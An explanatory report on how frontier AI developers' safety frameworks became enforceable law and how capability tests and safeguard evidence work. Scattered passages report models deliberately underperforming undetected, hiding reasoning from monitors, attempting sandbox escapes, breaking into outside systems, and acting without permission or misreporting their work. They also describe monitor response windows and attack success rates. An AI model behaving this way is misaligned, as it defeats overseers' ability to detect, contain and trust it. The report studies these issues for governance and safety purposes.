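# How AI companies' safety policies become auditable and enforceable

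## From company promises to legal duties

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, many of them have published policies on the worst harms those models might cause. In these policies, each company names the dangerous abilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises protective measures if a model has them. These promises were voluntary at first, but the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that build on them. A company that departs from its own policy may now also be breaking the law.

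### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. ChatGPT and Claude run on these models or smaller relatives of them, which can draft a letter, write software or explain a laboratory procedure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines frontier models by ability. State legislators wanted a definition that is easier to measure, so SB 53, California's frontier AI law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and the legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, noting that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk too (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

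Developers cannot fully predict what a new AI model will be able to do. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. Developers therefore need to test every AI model and decide beforehand what to do about a bad result.

A *safety framework* is a frontier AI developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well a protective measure holds. For example, an evaluator might ask the model a virologist's practical questions and compare its answers with those of experts. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires specific safeguards. A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational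 measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Anyone can buy an accurate wind gauge, but Bommasani and colleagues judge that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Two competent teams may test the same model and disagree about whether it has reached a threshold.

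### How the promises became law

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, and by its own account was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. The policy requires stricter safety measures for more dangerous models, in levels loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In that first version, Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could comply with the safety measures they required. That autumn, the UK government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies.

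The voluntary approach reached its widest form on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, contains eight promises. The companies said that they would:

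- assess the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model comes;
- explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds;
- lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
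- keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company;
- publish how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would raise risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share more with governments;
- explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

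Because of the words "if at all," a company could meet the last promise by stating that no outsider takes part. The signatories also chose their own thresholds, and the text includes no penalty and no body to check compliance.

Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows its last additions on 7 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing one. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on that list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are missing, though METR may have left out documents it does not count as policies of this kind. The twelve policies also differ in content. METR found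 capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

The first binding rules came from Europe. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from such models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, appeared in July 2025, and the duties took effect on 2 August. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that companies had to comply during the next twelve months, but it could not yet use its enforcement powers. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, spent the year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI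 models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then convened the expert group that wrote the California Report (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. On 29 September, Newsom signed a second bill, SB 53, which adopted key elements of the report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

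New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. SB 53 was a model for both laws, but not their only source. In June 2025, legislators in both states were already considering bills on published safety protocols and yearly outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would bring the three states' frontier safety rules under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

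### Why legislators built on company policies

A legislature could have written the tests and thresholds itself, as lawmakers do for lead in drinking water. The main reason for leaving them to the companies is that the companies know the most about their own models. Their staff understand the systems, they can run tests before anyone outside has access, and they hold the results. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design suitable risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to verify the developers' claims.

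The other reason is speed. Biosafety rules can name particular pathogens at the highest level because those pathogens exist, but the higher levels in Anthropic's first policy referred to AI systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before its models reached it. A company can revise a document like that in weeks. If a legislature wrote a particular test into a statute, every new model might pass it by the time the law took effect, or researchers might no longer trust it.

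Governments face what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for the science to settle may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose their methods and results is meant to ease this dilemma by giving officials evidence on which to base later rules. *Trust but Verify* is favorable to the California approach, but it is not an independent assessment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the earlier California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, has since moved to Anthropic.

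One objection is that companies under commercial pressure are writing the rules by which others will judge them. They can set a threshold too high, describe a safeguard so loosely that almost anything would satisfy it, or weaken a promise when it becomes expensive to keep. California's legislators accepted part of this criticism. They found that publishing a framework had become good practice in the industry, but that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent and too thin to protect the public. They therefore required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but left most of its content to the developers. Bommasani and colleagues defend this division of labour with cases from consumer products and energy, where they see benefits in both drawing on industry expertise and verifying safety claims independently. Without the verification, their argument gives little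 reason to prefer a company's framework to an outside rule.

### From a test to a penalty

Eight steps separate a laboratory result from a fine. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

1. Capability test: its staff, perhaps with outside biologists, measure how much help the model gives to people with basic scientific training.
2. Threshold: they compare the result with the level of ability that the company's framework marks as dangerous.
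3. Safeguard: if the model has reached that level, the company applies the measures that the framework requires, such as a misuse filter and stronger protection of the weights.
4. Evidence: it collects grounds for believing that the measures work, for instance by having experts try to get past the filter.
5. Release decision: managers judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is low enough to release the model or to use it widely inside the company.
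6. Disclosure: the company reports its tests and safeguards to the public, usually in a *system card* that accompanies the model, and may send further material to a government.
7. Outside check: an evaluator tests the model, an auditor examines company records, or a regulator asks questions.
8. Penalty: if the company has broken a legal duty, the authorities can act. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market; in California the Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

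Outsiders may help with the early tests, but the company controls everything up to and including the release decision. If an early test understates what the model can do, the model appears to fall short of the threshold, the framework requires no extra safeguard, and the company in good faith publishes a system card with a false conclusion. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedure would find nothing wrong. METR therefore checks whether a framework includes a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. It found such a plan in seven of the twelve frameworks.

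### Adequate, followed, effective

People who ask whether a company's safety policy "works" may be asking whether the policy is adequate, meaning that following it would keep the risk acceptably low, whether the company followed it, or whether the safeguard worked as intended.

The ski resort can easily get one of these right and another wrong. If the posted wind limit is far too high, the staff can obey it perfectly and still put skiers in danger. If the limit is sensible but the operator ignores it on a windy afternoon, the resort has broken its rule even if everyone gets down safely. The operator may also stop the lift at the right moment, only for the brake to fail.

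Each question also needs its own evidence. To judge adequacy, someone has to compare the thresholds and safeguards with a standard that the company did not write. To judge compliance, an auditor needs internal records showing the dates of the tests, the results that managers saw, and the reasons they gave for a release. To judge whether a safeguard works, evaluators need results from attack tests and from actual use. In July 2026, for example, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) presents the break-in as an early test for European regulators. The break-in is strong evidence that OpenAI's controls failed to contain the agent, but an investigator would need other evidence to determine whether OpenAI had departed from its framework or whether the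 framework demanded too little.

The laws do not cover the three questions equally. SB 53 most directly addresses compliance. It requires a large developer to do what its framework promises and prohibits materially false statements about the framework. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, so as the statute is written, it could publish a lax framework, follow it and still comply with the law. The European Commission has more room to judge whether a provider's measures are adequate, because it can request access to a model, evaluate it and require the provider to reduce the risks.

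## How company frameworks tie measured capabilities to required safeguards

SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers, so how they set them matters a good deal. A typical framework links a potential harm to safeguards in five steps. The company names the harm, describes what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, chooses tests as proxies for that ability, decides which results count as dangerous, and lists the safeguards those results require.

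### From a feared harm to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is designed to cover only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the building of stronger models. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it moved persuasion to its other policies. It also put several other dangers, including models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, on a research list while it worked out how to test for them.

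OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model for writing software, sets out the remaining steps for cybersecurity. A model meets the framework's lower threshold, called High, if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for software flaws and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). Because no single test measures this, OpenAI examined past attacks that had caused severe harm by either route and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or escape notice.

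It then paired each skill with a test. For discovering exploits, the model solves professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench tests consistency by having the model find and exploit real flaws in web applications from only a general description of the task. In Cyber Range, the model must carry out a whole operation across an emulated computer network.

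OpenAI acknowledges that these tests differ from a real attack. The puzzles follow scripted paths. CVE-Bench contains only web applications, where a flaw usually matters less than one in an operating system. Cyber Range has no defenders and less of the clutter found in networks people use. For these reasons, OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It calls the pass marks "canary thresholds" and applies the safeguards to any model that clears them all, even though it cannot tell whether the model is High.

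Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on the test. In the same system card, OpenAI reported two tests of whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work. On open-ended questions about errors in published protocols, every model scored below the median PhD scientist, who got 42%. On a set of virology questions, every model beat the median expert, who got 22.1%. OpenAI kept GPT-5.3-Codex at High for biology, as it had other models in the GPT-5 series.

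The last step is to attach safeguards to each rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, lists them by domain. A High rating in biology requires security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity requires the same, and "probably" also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. This ambiguous requirement was later disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

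### What Anthropic and OpenAI now require

OpenAI has a second threshold, Critical, above High. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. The company promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, the same standard applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

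Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November a model needed a safety review before it could move from sealed-off research systems to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor therefore has to check which document each promise comes from.

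An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic first had to put the next level of safeguards in place and confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, now lists capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits Anthropic to pause whenever its own safeguards are not ready. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. Much more now depends on how well Anthropic supports the conclusions in its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models and harm that could arise from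 use inside the company.

By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the new text three times. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for automated AI research refers to AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who checks a release decision therefore has to know which version applied when the decision was made.

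| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Thresholds | For AI research: AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. For weapons: the ability to help produce novel chemical or biological weapons | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens new ones |
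| When tests must run | For each Risk Report, with updates between reports on individual models | Before deployment; since the 2026 changes, also before internal use |
| Internal deployment | Covered in Risk Reports | Covered at Critical; at High, probably covered for cybersecurity |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may pause, but has no general duty to | High: no deployment. Critical: OpenAI must also minimise the risks during development |

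Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

In late 2025, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below the High capability level, and expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was stronger but not consistent enough to reach it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three tests.

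The new model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag puzzles and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, where it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for the older model. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of a High capability but could not rule one out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that uncertainty on X, where he called the model the company's first that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and "trusted access", which reserves advanced capabilities for approved users.

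Six months later, OpenAI used the same phrase about the next level up. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

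Test results from the preceding few days, along with expert assessments, had prompted the announcement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning, including during training, and call in staff to interrupt risky activity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the stronger controls to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

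OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the definite finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. During the test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

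Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, because Astra produced working attacks on well-defended software. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems without giving a number, and the announcement describes successes against one browser and one operating system. The classification therefore still depended on OpenAI's staff judging that these successes would carry over to other targets. That inference seems reasonable, though another company with the same results could have stayed at "cannot rule out" for longer.

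The rating affected OpenAI's own staff first. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, restricted access to them, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. Its monitors covered every use of the model with tools and could page a person to stop the work. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing.

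OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix vulnerabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

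### Where the tests fail as triggers

Critical safeguards are supposed to apply during development, but OpenAI could not learn that Astra might be Critical until it had a version good enough to test. Anthropic's first policy addressed this problem with a safety margin, under which tests were to give warning early enough that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

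Tests also stop distinguishing dangerous models from far more dangerous ones once models solve nearly everything in them. OpenAI used to report capture-the-flag results at high-school, college and professional level, and now reports only the professional ones. It replaced ExploitBench with a harder test, which restored some of the lost information but produced scores that can't be compared directly with the old ones. Outsiders therefore have few scores they can use to compare Astra with a model from early 2025.

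A low score can also mislead if the evaluators were poor at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Safety training can also lower scores. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking lost points by refusing or deflecting 30% of the questions. OpenAI cautiously counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

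These rules don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and holds back. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it tends to do so without instruction. Hidden underperformance couldn't have made Astra's cyber rating too low, because the model was already rated at the top level. But when a model scores just below a threshold, evaluators may be unable to tell whether it lacks an ability or is concealing it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

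Because these tests are so uncertain, companies increasingly rely on statements about what they cannot rule out, but they draw different conclusions from them. In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so it treated the model as High and added some protection. That same month, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like", but it still determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. Because of the doubt, it added some protection by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

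Whether the threshold for AI research has been met can depend on its wording. As Anthropic clarified it in April, the threshold requires AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the benchmark scores of its models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above two. Even a more precise estimate could still be disputed, because METR compared the speed-up with the pace just before October 2025, while Anthropic's original wording referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. Applying the threshold also requires a judgment about how much of the speed-up AI caused, and METR attributed most of it to AI.

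METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But a safeguard that depends on "reaching the threshold"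 could be triggered by either a single model or the company's research, depending on how that phrase is read.

### The case for leaving room for judgement

Anthropic's argument for flexibility comes from its first year under its stricter 2023 policy, which required new tests every three months. In one round, the company finished three days late because its staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities, and it replaced some tests named in the policy with ones it considered better. Anthropic says it may have broken the letter of the policy in both cases while learning more about the model. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

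OpenAI's reason for relying on expert judgement is that its tests are limited. If a model can pass all three cyber tests and still be unable to attack a defended network, a rule that converts scores directly into ratings will sometimes be wrong, and experts who can consider other evidence should do better. Judgement also lets a company act before it has proof, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and again with Astra in August. Anthropic did the same in November when it declared a threshold met based on expected progress.

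These are good arguments against mechanical scoring, but they apply less well to the other things companies have left flexible. Six months between tests is a long time in a field where OpenAI went from its first High cyber rating to its first Critical one in just under seven. The people who make the judgement also work for the company, which faces delayed releases, extra computing and customers whose work is blocked if the finding is positive. In 2026 OpenAI twice applied stronger measures before it had proof, which counts in its favour. Anthropic's August assessment is harder to judge, since METR looked at much the same evidence and thought the threshold might already have been crossed. METR could form that opinion only because Anthropic had given it a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. Someone with only the public text would have known the threshold but had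 little means of telling whether Anthropic had applied it correctly.

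## How a company shows that its safeguards are good enough

When a company treats a model as dangerous, its framework calls for safeguards, and the company must show that they work well enough. Some safeguards limit what users can do with the model, some protect the weights against theft, and some monitor the model's own behavior in training and inside the company. A company needs all three. For example, a filter that blocks every request for a weapon recipe doesn't stop someone who has stolen the weights, because they can run the model without the filter.

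### Evidence for each kind of safeguard

The first safeguard against a malicious user is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers also run classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests and answers, and they reserve some of the riskiest abilities for approved users. Evaluators can test these defences by sending forbidden requests and counting how many succeed. They also need to send legitimate requests, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden ones.

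Anthropic (2026) reports test results for Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, on the Transparency Hub, its website of model summaries. Testers gave Haiku 61 cyber-related requests that broke the company's rules and 61 permitted requests for security work, ten times each. Haiku refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. The much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the forbidden requests. These figures describe the models without the filters around them, so they don't show how much harmful help would reach a real user. To measure that, evaluators have to attack the model and its filters together, and the company has to check what the filters catch and miss in actual use.

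Safeguards against theft of the weights are harder to test. A company can hire specialists to attempt a break-in, and it can check its access records to see whether employees hold only the permissions they need. But it can't count failures the way it counts refusals, because a company that has detected no theft may have missed one. It also has good reason to publish little, since details of its defences would help a thief. Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses anyway. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed their reports. The company says it acts promptly on such reports.

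The model's own conduct became a practical problem in 2026, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it now relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments with no live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

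OpenAI monitors the model in stages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour even if OpenAI meets both time targets.

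Evaluators can test whether a monitor would catch a misbehaving model by assigning the model a harmful side task and telling it to hide the work. Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught Opus 5.5 when they could read its written reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden from them, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one of these tests. Anthropic's monitors do read the reasoning in practice, but the safeguard depends on that reasoning being candid, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an earlier OpenAI model to write down incriminating information.

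Containment needs its own tests. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their sandboxes. Anthropic built scenarios that tempted Opus 5.5 to cross such boundaries without being told to, and the model tried in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all these attempts low in severity, partly because the model reported them afterwards.

Some failures appear only in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that employees saw while trying out a model trained to work on long tasks. Tests before internal deployment had missed them, and OpenAI withdrew access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. Anthropic learned about a weakness in a similar way. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models got into real computer systems in three incidents because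 an outside firm had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose evaluators send 300 forbidden requests to a model with its filters on, and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the safeguards could have stopped them all by luck. If the safeguards fail on a fraction *p* of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance that they stop all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about 5% when the failure rate is 1%, and lower when the failure rate is higher, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

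The general shortcut is 3 divided by the number of trials, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It applies only when there are no failures.

With a bound of 1%, a service that received a million such requests could still fail 10,000 times. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, evaluators would need 30,000 trials without a failure. An attacker who can make 300 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

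Attempts in real tests are rarely independent. Gray Swan, a security firm, makes an automated tool that adapts its attacks to the model it is attacking. Anthropic used it to make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Fable 5.1 was operating a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. Attempts within a scenario have a lot in common, so this test provides less evidence about a new scenario than 2,800 independent attempts would. A real attacker can also choose the scenario, and the tool succeeded at least once in two of the 14.

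The sampling bound covers only requests like the ones evaluators sent. Attackers look for the weakest point instead of drawing at random from such requests. They learn from each refusal and can reuse or share whatever works, so a safeguard with a tiny average failure rate may fail nearly every time for the few people who have found a gap.

Anthropic's results show how much the attacker's preparation can matter. In another test, Gray Swan used an attacker trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5, but in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. Much of that improvement is probably real, but the attacker had practised on older models, so the result is weaker evidence about one that practises on Haiku 5.5.

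A new model version can also make old test results out of date. Fable 5 had an attack success rate of 2.50%, about 35 times that of its successor, Fable 5.1. A newer version can also do worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and OpenAI decided not to release it. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. A developer that had relied on the older model's results would have missed both problems.

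### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Companies present this evidence in several documents. A system card covers one model, or a few related ones, at release, while a risk report covers the whole company. A reader often needs both to check a single model. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on the August 2026 Risk Report to explain why Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

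In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with critical reviews by METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and admitted that some disagreements remained unresolved. Its first full Risk Report followed in February 2026. For each way that a model might cause catastrophe, the report sets out the threat and then argues from numbered claims. The claims about sabotage start with reasons to expect little trouble, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives created by training, and then give the results of tests on the current models.

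In its second Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The incidents had made Anthropic less sure of its earlier estimate, but it had not found that its models behaved any worse. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was reassured by how many mistakes the company disclosed, but only on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst ones.

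A safety case is more demanding than either document, because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed.

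Here is a simplified safety case for a public chatbot that knows a lot of biology:

| Part | Example | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the chatbot adds very little to the chance that an amateur makes a known biological weapon | Nobody has agreed what "very little" means |
| Argument | The model could help, but its safeguards stop nearly all such help and staff would notice a persistent user | It leaves out a route to harm, such as theft of the weights |
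| Evidence | Attack tests on the model with its filters on, and records from actual use | Real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the testers |
| Assumptions | The filters cover all traffic, and the released model is the one that evaluators tested | Some traffic bypasses the filters, or the company updates the model |

The assumptions are easy to overlook because a test of the filters takes them for granted. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. For the next eleven months, those classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, which presumably limited the danger. But an attack test could not have revealed the gap, because it would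 have measured a filter that was switched on. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August Risk Report.

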